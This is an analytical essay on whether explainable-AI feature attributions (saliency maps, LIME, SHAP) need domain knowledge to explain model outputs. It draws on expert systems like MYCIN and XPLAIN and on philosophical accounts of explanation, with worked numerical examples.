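# Whether explainable AI methods need background knowledge to explain

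## Feature attributions and what an explanation has to say

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field that develops methods for making the outputs of machine learning models understandable to people. A machine learning model is a function that a computer fits to data. It takes an input, such as a patient's record or a photograph, and returns an output, such as a risk score or a label. Large models contain so many adjustable numbers that even the engineers who build them usually cannot tell from those numbers why a particular input led to a particular output. Doctors, loan officers and scientists who have to act on an output often want to know why the model produced it.

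Features are the individual measurements that make up an input, such as a patient's age or the brightness of one pixel. A feature attribution scores each feature for its share in one model output. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the predominant approach in XAI. On their own, the scores are a feature highlight, which shows which features mattered but not why.

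Researchers in machine learning, the sciences and philosophy disagree about what must be added to a highlight before it explains anything. Many point to background knowledge, meaning information that people use in explaining and that neither the model nor the input contains. They usually mean domain knowledge, which is background knowledge about the subject of the data, such as medicine, chemistry or lending.

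### Three ways of scoring features

A saliency map shows how sensitive a trained image classifier's score for a label, such as "dog", is to each pixel in an image. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes the map by taking the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would alter the score most, and they often lie on the object itself. Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to locate objects in a public competition and got 46.4% of the test images wrong, a respectable result for a classifier trained only on image labels, without marked object positions.

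LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, works with any model. It first splits the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words in a text or patches of an image. It then makes many variants of the input with some parts missing, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum of the parts to the model's outputs, counting variants close to the original more heavily. The result is a short list of parts with positive or negative weights. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" in favour of the prediction and "no fatigue" against it.

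Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP method on them. Besides the model and the input, the calculation needs a reference input, also called a baseline: the input, or set of inputs, against which the method measures each feature's contribution. Write N for the set of all n features, and v(S) for the model's output when the features in a set S keep their actual values and all other features take their reference values. The score of feature i is then

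φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The right-hand bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set S. The fraction in front is the probability that, if the features enter one at a time in random order, exactly the members of S enter before i. So the Shapley value is the average change that a feature brings, taken over all possible orders.

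Take a model with two features and the formula f = 2a + b + ab. The input is a = b = 1, which gives an output of 4, and the reference input is (0,0), which gives 0. With only a at its actual value the output is 2, and with only b it is 1. Two features can enter in two orders:

| Order of entry | Change when a enters | Change when b enters |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 2 − 0 = 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| b, then a | 4 − 1 = 3 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
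| Average (Shapley value) | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Feature a gets credit for the term 2a and feature b for the term b. The product ab, which equals 1 here, depends on both features, and the averaging splits it equally between them.

### What 2.5 and 1.5 tell a reader

The two scores add up to 4, which is the whole difference between this output and the reference output. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that, for a given definition of a missing feature, Shapley values are the only additive scores that satisfy it and two other reasonable conditions. A reader can also conclude from the scores that a contributed more than b, on average over the two orders.

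The scores leave much else about the model undetermined. The formulas 2.5a + 1.5b and a + 3ab produce exactly the same scores for the same input and reference, but the features act separately in the first, while in the second b has no effect unless a is present. The scores are also a poor guide to what would happen if one feature changed. In the original model, setting b to 0 lowers the output by 2, and setting a to 0 lowers it by 3.

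A saliency calculation would give the same numbers, since the derivatives of f at this input are 3 for a and 2 for b. LIME, if it treated a missing feature as 0 and kept both features, would give a score between 2.5 and 3 for a and between 1.5 and 2 for b, depending on how heavily it weighted variants near the original. None of these answers is a mistake. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use a similar two-feature model to show that attribution scores differ because they are based on different comparisons, and that a new reference input can change the scores while the model stays the same. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

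All the gaps so far concern the model, and anyone who has the formula can close them without domain knowledge. Some weaknesses of a feature highlight come from reducing a function to two numbers rather than from missing background knowledge.

Knowing the formula still leaves gaps, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on what a and b stand for. Suppose the model rates hospital patients for their risk of readmission, with a = 1 for patients who take insulin and b = 1 for patients with a diabetes diagnosis. Setting a to 0 cuts the risk rating from 4 to 1, but nobody who knows what insulin does would advise the patient to stop taking it. Patients on insulin may have more advanced disease, in which case the drug is a sign of the risk and not its source. The scores are consistent with that explanation, but also with insulin causing the risk.

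A feature can even get a high score without carrying any information about the outcome. Haufe and colleagues construct a case with two features, where x₁ is the true outcome minus a nuisance quantity and x₂ is the nuisance quantity. The best possible model adds the two, which cancels the nuisance and recovers the outcome exactly. With x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 and a reference input of (0,0), the Shapley values are 3 and 1, although x₂ alone is useless for predicting the outcome. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable. In Haufe and colleagues' medical version, a disease depends on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure shifts with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees age highlighted could easily mistake it for a risk factor.

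This misreading seems to be common. According to *Feature salience* (2026), many users and developers of attribution methods believe that features with strong scores are informative about the prediction task. Whether the method is at fault depends on what the reader wanted to know. A nonzero score for age correctly shows that the model uses age, but it misleads a reader who wanted to learn about the disease.

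### Two things to explain

Philosophers of science call the thing to be explained the explanandum, and whatever explains it the explanans. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, attribute much of the confusion in explainable AI to researchers not stating their explanandum. They list candidates including the model's prediction, the real quantity the model tries to predict, and an element inside the model.

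A model-directed explanation states why the model gave its output, such as why it gave this patient a risk rating of 4. A world-directed explanation is about the phenomenon behind the data the model learned from, such as why patients like this one return to hospital. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) make nearly the same distinction between a narrow reading of XAI, as explaining the AI system, and a broad reading, as also explaining the processes in the world that make the model's predictions succeed. The same method can serve both purposes. LIME may help an engineer understand a classifier's individual decisions, and it may help a biologist who has no interest in the classifier notice a pattern in the data and look for its cause.

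Success with one explanandum does not ensure success with the other. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes from their chemical sequences, is very accurate, but Boge and Mosig argue that its predictions alone do not explain why proteins fold as they do, because they supply no mechanism. The same gap appears in ordinary tables of data. *FADO* (2026), which presents a method for learning causal explanations, separates whether a feature helps predict an outcome from how the outcome would change, on average, if someone intervened on that feature. In the hospital example, insulin could predict the outcome very well and still be the wrong thing to intervene on.

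The two explananda are harder to separate than these examples suggest. The question of why the model gives any weight to age is about the model, but the answer (age corrects the blood pressure reading) depends on how age and blood pressure are related in the training data. Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can meaningfully interpret a model's behaviour without knowing the correlations or causal structure of its data. That seems right for questions about the role a feature plays, but less obviously right for the question of how the model got from this input to this output.

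### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can fail in faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what the model did, or in plausibility, which is how convincing it is to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

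People judge whether an explanation is plausible by comparing it with their domain knowledge. Haufe and colleagues note that a radiologist would probably trust a cancer diagnosis more if told that it rested on the same patch of tissue that had looked cancerous to them. But that is a reason for trust only if the diagnosis did rest on that patch. Freiesleben and König complain that many researchers tune their methods until the pictures match human intuition. They argue that this produces a justification (good reasons for a decision) instead of an explanation (the actual reasons).

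A faithful explanation can also be useful because it looks absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out test messages correctly. LIME showed that some predictions depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host". The classifier had picked up a quirk of the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. To see that something was wrong, a person had to know that these words have nothing to do with religion.

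Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, holds that in scientific explanation the explanans and explanandum must both be true. In a model-directed explanation, the explanans is a claim about the model, so the corresponding requirement is faithfulness to the model. But any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. The scores 2.5 and 1.5, for instance, omit the product term ab. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. That degree is difficult to measure because researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, and the results of indirect tests can vary with the task and the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

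### The background knowledge at issue

People who argue about "background knowledge" in XAI sometimes mean different things by it. At least six kinds come up, and all of them are useful for the hospital model.

- Reference cases. The input (0,0) stands for a patient with no diabetes and no insulin. Someone has to decide that this is the right patient to compare with, and a doctor might prefer a typical diabetic.
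- Causal structure. Knowing whether insulin use leads to readmission, or merely accompanies severe disease, settles what a high score for insulin can mean in practice.
- Possible combinations of values. The Shapley calculation ran the model on a patient who takes insulin without a diabetes diagnosis, and a hospital will hardly ever meet one. Freiesleben and König warn that models behave erratically on inputs unlike anything in their training data, which makes scores from such inputs hard to interpret.
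- Concepts, meaning properties that people in the domain have a name for, as opposed to raw inputs such as pixels. A poor choice of parts can hide the explanation altogether. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro": no list of image patches can express that the colour of the whole picture made the difference.
- Mechanisms. Even a correct causal claim about readmission leaves open how the disease brings patients back to hospital, and a physician can often fill that in.
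- What the reader already knows. A specialist may need only the word "insulin", whereas a patient may need several sentences.

The "background dataset" that SHAP's documentation asks users to supply is a sample of inputs, not a store of background knowledge. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the software simulates a missing feature by filling in its values from the sample. If the sample consists of zeros, "missing" means zero. The choice of sample matters a great deal because, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out, a different sample defines a different Shapley value as the correct answer. A person may use domain knowledge to choose the sample, but the rows themselves contain no statement about what the features mean, what causes what, or which combinations can occur.

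### How strong the claim is

The strongest position is that domain knowledge is part of every explanation, whatever is being explained. On this view, the attributions 2.5 and 1.5 explain nothing until someone adds knowledge about insulin and diabetes. Schuster and Boge (2025) come close to this position in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, where they write that XAI methods "generally need to be supported by relevant background knowledge" before they provide explanations in the proper sense.

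A more moderate position is that only some explananda require domain knowledge. World-directed explanations are the obvious candidates. Boge and Mosig, whom Schuster and Boge cite for their remark, argue mainly about these. On their account, a researcher combines the output of an XAI method with domain knowledge to form a hypothesis about the world, which then needs testing. They add that any scientific model needs background knowledge before it helps anyone understand anything. If so, this need is not a defect specific to XAI.

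The most modest position is that domain knowledge only helps people use an explanation that is already complete. Ribeiro and colleagues are most naturally read as holding this position. For them, explaining a prediction means presenting text or images that show how the parts of the input relate to it, and domain knowledge enters afterwards, when a doctor decides whether to accept the prediction. Freiesleben and König separate the question of what counts as an explanation from the question of which explanations are good for a particular person. This helps tell the modest position from the other two, because only the modest position limits domain knowledge to the second question.

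One can also accept that explanations always involve some background knowledge and still deny that they always involve domain knowledge. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and the choice of (0,0) as the reference input is one such assumption. But a programmer who knows nothing about medicine could make that choice out of habit. The formula is an even stronger challenge to the boldest position, that every explanation needs domain knowledge. Given f = 2a + b + ab and the input a = b = 1, anyone can work out why the output is 4 without knowing anything about insulin. If that derivation explains the output, then at least one explanation needs no domain knowledge, and those who disagree have to say what the derivation is missing.

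## The argument that explanation requires domain knowledge

Some people would say that a reader who can see the whole formula f = 2a + b + ab still lacks an explanation. Researchers met the same difficulty in the 1970s and 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Anyone could inspect the rules. MYCIN, built at Stanford University, helped physicians identify the organisms causing an infection and choose antibiotics. When users questioned its reasoning, it printed the rules it was applying. These printouts accurately showed how the program reasoned, but they were of surprisingly little use to medical students.

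### A rule without its reason

*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) describes an attempt to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Tetracycline is an antibiotic that settles in a child's developing bones and can blacken the permanent teeth. The program contained neither fact, so it could print the rule and apply it correctly but could not tell a student why a six-year-old shouldn't take the drug.

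MYCIN did have a command called WHY, with a narrow meaning. In one sample session the program requests a fact about the patient: is he a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection? Typing WHY brings up the rule that would use the answer, which concerns whether the patient's immune system is suppressed. Typing it again leads to a rule about corticosteroids, and a third time to the question of which organisms are causing the patient's meningitis. The user learns how each request serves the program's search, but not why steroids should point to particular bacteria. (They weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection.)

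Some of MYCIN's rules need hardly any support. "If the patient is male, then the patient is not pregnant" rests on common knowledge, and Clancey thinks saying so is enough to explain it. Causal rules need more, and their explanations have no natural stopping point. He expands the tetracycline rule into a chain: the drug binds in growing bone, the teeth discolour, this is an undesirable change to the body, so doctors should not give the drug. The chain omits how the binding happens and which molecules take part, and a few more steps would lead to chemical bonding theory. Most readers are probably satisfied once they hear about the teeth, and Clancey concludes that an explanation satisfies people when it connects with ideas they already have.

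A satisfying explanation can still be false. Medical students long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but it still helps students remember the rule.

### Reasons stored beside the program

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, reports the same gap in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. Too much digitalis is poisonous, and patients with high blood calcium are more sensitive to it, so the program set a reduction factor to 0.75 when calcium was above a threshold. Its printed explanation described that step accurately, along with some record-keeping more likely to confuse a physician than help, but left out the medical reason for the reduction. Calcium and digitalis both make it more likely that other parts of the heart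 will take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm.

In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows ran the program and asked questions aloud. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program worked well without this information. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, an earlier account of the work, compares this to someone baking a good cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

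His solution, the XPLAIN system, kept two stores of medical knowledge apart from the finished program. The domain model held causal facts, for instance that low potassium has the same effect on the heart's pacemaking as high calcium. The domain principles held methods, such as reducing the dose of a drug when the patient has a condition that makes the drug more dangerous. An automatic programmer combined the two. It started from the goal "Administer Digitalis", broke it into smaller steps until it had working code, and recorded how it derived the code. It matched the dose-reduction principle against the causal facts to work out which conditions the finished program should check for. When a user asked why the program requested the patient's potassium level, XPLAIN could trace the request back through the record and print the causal explanation.

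This is good evidence that a faithful report of a program's steps can omit something users want, and that the missing part can be domain knowledge. However, it only partly applies to modern models. XPLAIN's code was derived from the medical reasons it gave, so those reasons were part of the program's true history, whereas nobody used a theory of diabetes to set the weights of a neural network. If a doctor explains a high score for insulin by saying that patients on insulin have more advanced disease, the doctor is adding a reason afterwards, and the model may have learned the pattern for some other reason.

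Swartout and Clancey also use the word "justification" differently. Swartout grants that older programs could explain what they did, and reserves "justification" for showing that their actions were reasonable in light of the domain's principles. Clancey uses "explain" and "justify" as synonyms. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) was also less sure what a justification is. He had once thought of it as objective documentation of why a rule is correct, but now saw it as a design rationale, a record of why people built the system as they did. He thought that any number of such rationales were possible for or against the same rule.

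### The argument for trained models

A trained neural network has no hand-written rules to show, so XAI methods offer feature attributions instead. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019) call a heatmap or a list of important variables an interpretation, because it presents a property of the model in terms people understand. They argue that an interpretation explains something "only with further contextual information", which must come from domain knowledge and suit the goal of the analysis.

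Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020) make a similar complaint in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*. They define a quasi-explanation as an explanation that contains terms foreign to the domain, such as distances, weights or hidden layers. It may make sense to a data scientist, but a doctor can do little with it.

In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) write that "explainability does not exist without domain knowledge to compare to". They define explainability as the ability to map an interpretation of a model onto existing knowledge in the relevant science.

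None of them sets the argument out in numbered steps, but their shared reasoning comes to something like this:

1. A feature highlight shows which inputs mattered to an output and leaves open why they mattered.
2. An explanation has to answer a why-question.
3. Why an input mattered depends on facts about the subject of the data, such as what insulin does.
4. Neither the model nor the input contains those facts.
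5. So a highlight becomes an explanation only when someone joins it to domain knowledge.

The first premise is true by the definition of a highlight. The argument depends mainly on the third, which is ambiguous. "Why did insulin matter?" can be a question about patients, in which case the answer depends on what insulin does, or about the model's arithmetic, in which case the answer is in the formula.

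The claim that the model lacks the relevant facts is also open to doubt. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. (Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal workings.) A network trained on thousands of patient records has surely learned some regularities about diabetes. But records of ordinary care can show the same pattern whether insulin leads to readmission or merely accompanies severe disease, so the fourth premise still seems to hold for causal facts of that kind.

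### How the definitions differ

Kovalerchuk and colleagues give the example of a rule that assigns a case to class 1 if x₁ is above 5, x₂ is below 7 and x₃ is above 10. If the three variables are ordinary medical measurements and the rule is accurate on new patients, a doctor can understand and apply it but may have no idea why it works. Kovalerchuk and colleagues call such a model explainable but not yet explained. It becomes explained when a domain expert accepts it based on both its accuracy and domain knowledge from outside the dataset.

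Gambhir and colleagues would describe the same rule as interpretable but not explainable. One of their examples is the formulas astronomers use for the density of dark matter around galaxies. Physicists know how each parameter changes the curve but can't say why the curve has that shape. The two works make roughly the same distinction but use "explainable" for opposite sides of it.

| | Before domain knowledge supplies the reasons | What has to be added | Result |
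|---|---|---|---|
| Roscher and colleagues | Interpretation | Context from domain knowledge, related to the goal of the analysis | Explanation |
| Kovalerchuk and colleagues | Explainable model, stated in domain terms | Acceptance by an expert, based on accuracy and domain knowledge | Explained model |
| Gambhir and colleagues | Interpretability | A link between the interpretation and existing scientific knowledge | Explainability |

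Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a classifier of religious messages relied on the header word "Posting". No expert would accept that model on the basis of domain knowledge, so under the acceptance requirement it could never count as explained. Yet learning that it relied on "Posting" seems to explain its predictions rather well. Kovalerchuk and colleagues' definition is closer to what Swartout calls justification, and an explanation is often most valuable when it reveals that a model has no good justification.

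Their objection to judging importance by a model's coefficients is that coefficients depend on the units. Suppose a model's score is 2 times an object's length in decimetres plus 5 times its weight in kilograms, so that weight seems more important. If length is measured in metres instead, its coefficient becomes 20, and length seems more important. The objection is sound for coefficients and for saliency scores, which are derivatives, but it does not apply to Shapley values, so some of what looks like missing domain knowledge is a poor choice of score. If the object is 2 decimetres longer than the reference object, length contributes 2 × 2 = 4 to the score, and in metres it contributes 20 × 0.2, which is also 4.

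Domain knowledge is still needed to decide how large a difference matters. Kovalerchuk and colleagues consider a rule that covers a range of 10 metres and 50 kilograms. If differences below 2 metres and 5 kilograms are negligible, the range spans 5 meaningful units of length and 10 of weight. If the weight threshold is 25 kilograms instead, the range spans only 2 units of weight, and the apparent sensitivity to the two variables reverses. Only someone who knows what the objects are for can choose between the two thresholds.

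Roscher and colleagues say only that algorithms alone usually cannot provide explanations, and they allow that an analysis of features might be enough for some regulatory purposes. They also distinguish scientific explanations from algorithmic ones, which aim to reveal the causes of a model's decision. Some of the context they ask for isn't domain knowledge. For example, they point out that several cases can share the same important variables but in a different order of importance, and that this may be key to understanding the model's overall behaviour. An analyst could notice it by comparing the rankings, without knowing what the variables mean.

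### Explaining by deduction

Philosophers of science have developed accounts of explanation that offer a way to test the argument without relying on anyone's definition of "explainable". The oldest modern account is the deductive-nomological one, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948. On this account, to explain something is to deduce it from true premises, at least one of which is a law that the deduction needs. For example, we can explain why a steel ball on a table moves by deducing it from the law that magnets attract ferrous metals and the fact that someone has brought a magnet close to the ball.

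Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that this account and three others apply to neural networks as they do to anything else. Their example is an 18-layer network that rates the density of breast tissue in mammograms. The explanans consists of all the network's weights and connections, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that assigns the image to the most probable class. The classification follows from these by deduction. The list would be very long, but they argue that complexity makes an explanation harder to understand and does not stop it from being an explanation. They reason that if one law explains an event, a hundred smaller laws that together imply that law also explain the event.

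If they are right, the third premise fails for model-directed explanations, because nothing on that list is a fact about breast tissue. Background knowledge still matters, since Erasmus and colleagues say that whether something is explainable depends partly on "background theories and evidence". For example, nobody can explain why salt dissolved by claiming that only hexed salt dissolves, because the claim contradicts what chemists know. For a network, the corresponding check is whether the weights and the arithmetic are correct, which requires no medical knowledge.

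A well-known puzzle about deduction shows why it matters what is being explained. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole and the angle of the sun. One can also deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Now suppose a program estimates the heights of flagpoles from photographs of their shadows. The length of the shadow does explain the program's output. A person needs to know something about poles and shadows to avoid thinking that the shadow explains the pole's height, but not to explain the program's output.

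Deduction is also too easy a test for feature attributions. The scores 2.5 and 1.5 add up to 4, so anyone who knows that the scores must sum to the output can deduce the output from them. The same deduction works for scores of 4 and 0. If deduction from a general rule were enough, any scores that sum to 4 would explain the output equally well.

Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, rejects the attempt to apply these accounts to networks. He thinks the claim of Erasmus and colleagues is trivial if "explanation" just means whatever physically or computationally produced the output, known or unknown, and false if it means that people can always give a true description of what produced the output. His reasons are that a network's weights are particular facts about one artefact and not laws, that nobody can make sense of how the weights relate to the inputs, and that people cannot verify the weights because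 they have no direct access to the hidden layers. He adds that many different settings of the weights can be equally accurate, so nobody can tell which one produced a given output.

The last two reasons seem weak. Gambhir and colleagues note that deep learning models in science are typically computer code that a person can fully inspect, even if it is nearly impossible to understand in practice. Many settings of the weights would fit the training data equally well, so the data do not determine the weights, but someone who has the model's file can still read them. Páez's point about access does apply to a proprietary model whose owner keeps the file secret.

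His point about laws is better, but he is inconsistent about it. He writes that there is nothing general in a trained model, but earlier in the same chapter he writes that models are akin to laws of nature because they cover infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs. Both descriptions are partly right, since a formula like 2a + b + ab holds for every input but only for one model. There is probably no definite answer to whether that is general enough to be a law, so the deductive account is a poor standard for judging model-directed explanation.

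Erasmus and colleagues also use other accounts of explanation, including causal and mechanistic ones, but Páez objects that a network is a mathematical object with no genuine mechanism. Kästner and Crook (2024) disagree. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, they argue that researchers should look for mechanisms in trained systems, because XAI methods that divide a system into parts fail to show how it works as a whole. Causal talk about networks is hard to dismiss as mere analogy, because researchers can change a number inside a running network and observe how the output changes, much as biologists do with cells.

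### What would have happened otherwise

The philosopher James Woodward's 2003 interventionist account drops the requirement for laws. Explaining why a variable Y has its value takes a generalization that connects changes in some variable X with changes in Y, and a statement of X's actual value. The generalization must be at least approximately right about the actual case and about at least one case in which an intervention on X changes Y. An explanation lets people answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. As Páez notes, several philosophers have applied this approach to XAI, and it suits machine learning well because anyone with access to a model can change an input and run it again.

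The formula f = 2a + b + ab passes easily because it gives 4 for the actual input and correctly predicts that setting b to 0 would lower the output to 2. The scores 2.5 and 1.5 do less well, because each is 0.5 less than the effect of removing its feature. LIME fits a whole formula, which would be 2.5a + 1.5b − 0.25 if it weighted all four combinations of a and b equally. That formula is off by 0.25 at each of the four inputs, so whether it explains the output depends on how much error one will tolerate.

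The interventionist account supports the complaint that a highlight alone is not an explanation. A map of important pixels shows a reader where to look but gives no generalization about what happens when those pixels change. The missing generalization is about the model, so an engineer with no medical knowledge can find it by running the model on more inputs. On this account, then, the second premise is true, but the third is false for explanations of the model.

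To explain why patients return to hospital, rather than just the patterns in the data, a generalization has to predict what happens when someone intervenes on a patient. Setting a variable to 0 in a spreadsheet is not such an intervention, so the formula doesn't show whether stopping insulin would raise or lower the risk of readmission. Someone must already know this or find it out through an experiment or a careful causal analysis.

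Páez borrows an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt to show the difference between naming a cause and understanding it. A student who answers "carbon dioxide" when asked why the planet is warming has named the right cause, but without some theory of the greenhouse effect, the student does not understand why warming happens. A feature highlight is at best like the student's answer, and at worst it marks a feature that isn't a cause.

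### Explanations as answers to questions

Bas van Fraassen's pragmatic account, published in 1980, seems the most favourable to the argument, because background knowledge is part of the account. In his view, an explanation is an answer to a why-question. A why-question consists of a topic (this patient's risk rating is 4), a contrast class (4 and not some other rating), and a relation of relevance that determines what sort of thing counts as an answer. The question arises only if background knowledge implies that the topic is true and the alternatives are false. That knowledge also helps determine how good an answer is.

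In the hospital example, a patient with a diabetes diagnosis who does not take insulin gets a rating of 1, and a patient who takes insulin without a diagnosis gets a 2. If someone asks why a third patient is rated 4 when the first is rated 1, the answer is insulin. If the comparison is with the second patient, the answer is the diagnosis. The explanation for the same rating of 4 therefore depends on the comparison. Roscher and colleagues similarly say that "Why is the decision made?" needs a different explanation from "Why is the decision for A different from the decision for B?"

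Van Fraassen's account supports the claim that every explanation involves background knowledge, but it gives much less support to the claim that every explanation involves domain knowledge. A doctor who wants to know what makes the patient likely to return is asking a proper why-question, and medical facts are relevant to the answer. A programmer who is looking for a bug and wants to know which terms of the formula produced the 4 is also asking a proper why-question, but there the relevant knowledge is arithmetic.

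The account's flexibility is also its weakness, because it sets no limit on what may count as relevant. A questioner could choose a relation under which almost any true statement is an answer. Páez complains that people who use pragmatic theories in AI tend to describe how the word "explanation" is used and neglect what explanations ought to be like. Erasmus and colleagues object to letting the audience decide what counts as an explanation. They hold that an explanation nobody understands is still an explanation, and that people who are learning often explain things they do not understand.

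### Highlights as complete explanations

Roscher and colleagues argue that definitions of explanation that require only highlighted features tacitly assume that the terms in an explanation need no further explaining. They quote a 2018 definition by Grégoire Montavon and colleagues, in which an explanation is "the collection of features of the interpretable domain" that contributed to a decision in a given example. By this definition, LIME's list of "sneeze" and "headache" is a complete explanation of why a model predicted flu.

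That reply is fair, but the definition still describes something useful. The phrase "interpretable domain" already brings in some background knowledge, since somebody has to choose features that people can understand, such as words or patches of an image. By the interventionist standard, the definition's real omission is how the features contributed, and medical knowledge would not supply that. A physician can plausibly explain why headaches suggest flu without knowing whether this model would change its prediction if the headache went away.

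Another defence of XAI methods starts from the fact that scientists routinely explain things with models they know to be false. Physicists ignore friction and treat gas molecules as points. Such idealizations help people understand because they leave out what makes little difference. A simple formula that imitates a complex network could be an idealization of the same kind. Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's observation that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model, so the original would be redundant. He concludes that simplified models of a network need only be "true enough".

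Whether an explanation is true enough depends on its use. Treating molecules as points works for thin gases and fails for dense ones, and physicists know roughly where the boundary lies. The formula 2.5a + 1.5b − 0.25 gives 3.75 where the hospital's model gives 4. That error is harmless if the hospital calls back every patient rated above 3, and serious if the threshold is 3.9. Someone with only the model can measure the error, but must know how the hospital works to judge whether it matters. The defence therefore answers the objection that highlights fail simply because they are incomplete, though deciding which omissions are acceptable still depends partly on domain knowledge.

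### Whether everything needs interpreting

A sceptic can grant that highlights require background knowledge and reply that all other explanations do too. Nobody can read a thermometer without knowing what it measures, or follow a textbook on heart disease without knowing what a heart is. The derivation of 4 from 2a + b + ab is meaningless to someone who cannot do algebra. If a need for interpretation disqualified feature attributions, it would disqualify every other explanation as well. Gambhir and colleagues would accept much of this, since they see the need for domain knowledge as real but not specific to AI. They start from the principle that machine learning models differ from classical scientific models only in size, and they count the unexplained constants of particle physics as failures of explainability too.

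Clancey's experience with the tetracycline rule suggests an answer to the sceptic. When he first puzzled over the rule in 1975, he understood every word of it but could not see why it was correct. He lacked a fact about bones and teeth that belonged in the explanation itself. Needing a fact of this kind shows that an explanation is incomplete, but needing to learn its vocabulary does not. By this test, a reader of the hospital model's scores who knows what "insulin" means but can't tell whether insulin causes readmission is missing a premise, while one who doesn't know the word only has trouble reading the scores.

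The distinction also limits how far an explanation must go. One can always ask how tetracycline binds to bone, but someone deciding whether to prescribe it to a child has an answer once they learn that it can stain developing teeth. Which facts are missing depends on the question, so a highlight that fully answers one question can leave out much of what another requires.

### How much depends on the word

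Gambhir and colleagues conclude that explainability requires domain knowledge, but this follows directly from their definition of explainability as a link to domain knowledge. They acknowledge that whether their definitions are good ones is an open question. Kovalerchuk and colleagues also include the expert's domain knowledge in their definition of an explained model. The other side likewise builds its conclusion into a definition, since anyone who accepts Montavon's must count a highlight as an explanation.

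Researchers even differ on whether interpretation or explanation comes first. Roscher et al. and Gambhir et al. put interpretation first. For Erasmus et al., explanation comes first, and interpretation turns it into another explanation that people find easier to understand. Páez calls simply stipulating a definition "entirely unworkable and arbitrary", and would rather give up the word. He proposes asking whether people *understand* a model, which they show by what they can do with it, such as predicting how it would behave under other conditions or repairing it.

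The argument can be restated without the word "explanation", as a claim about which questions someone can answer with only the model and the input. A programmer who has both can say what the output would be if the patient had no diabetes diagnosis, but cannot say whether the patient should stop taking insulin, however long they study the formula. Both facts hold however "explanation" is defined. The argument therefore shows that some questions require domain knowledge, but not that all explanation does, as its defenders conclude.

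### What each question requires

The claim that every explanation needs domain knowledge fails for the question of how a model got from one input to one output, unless explanation is defined to require such knowledge. The model's formula and the input are enough on the interventionist account, and on the deductive account if the model's own rules can count as laws. They are also enough on van Fraassen's account when the person asking wants to know about the computation. If a highlight gives too little information to answer the question, the remedy is more information about the model. This leaves only the more modest claim that domain knowledge helps people judge and use an explanation that is already complete.

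It is harder to say what one must know to explain why a model gives a feature its weight. In the case from Haufe and colleagues, a model used age because normal blood pressure shifts with age. That fact is about patients and is in neither the model nor the single input, so it counts as background knowledge. But a statistician with no medical training could find it in the training data. The moderate position, that some things can't be explained without domain knowledge, therefore holds here in a weak form. The explanation needs a fact about the domain, but not necessarily prior expertise in it. Explaining why blood pressure shifts with age does require expertise in physiology.

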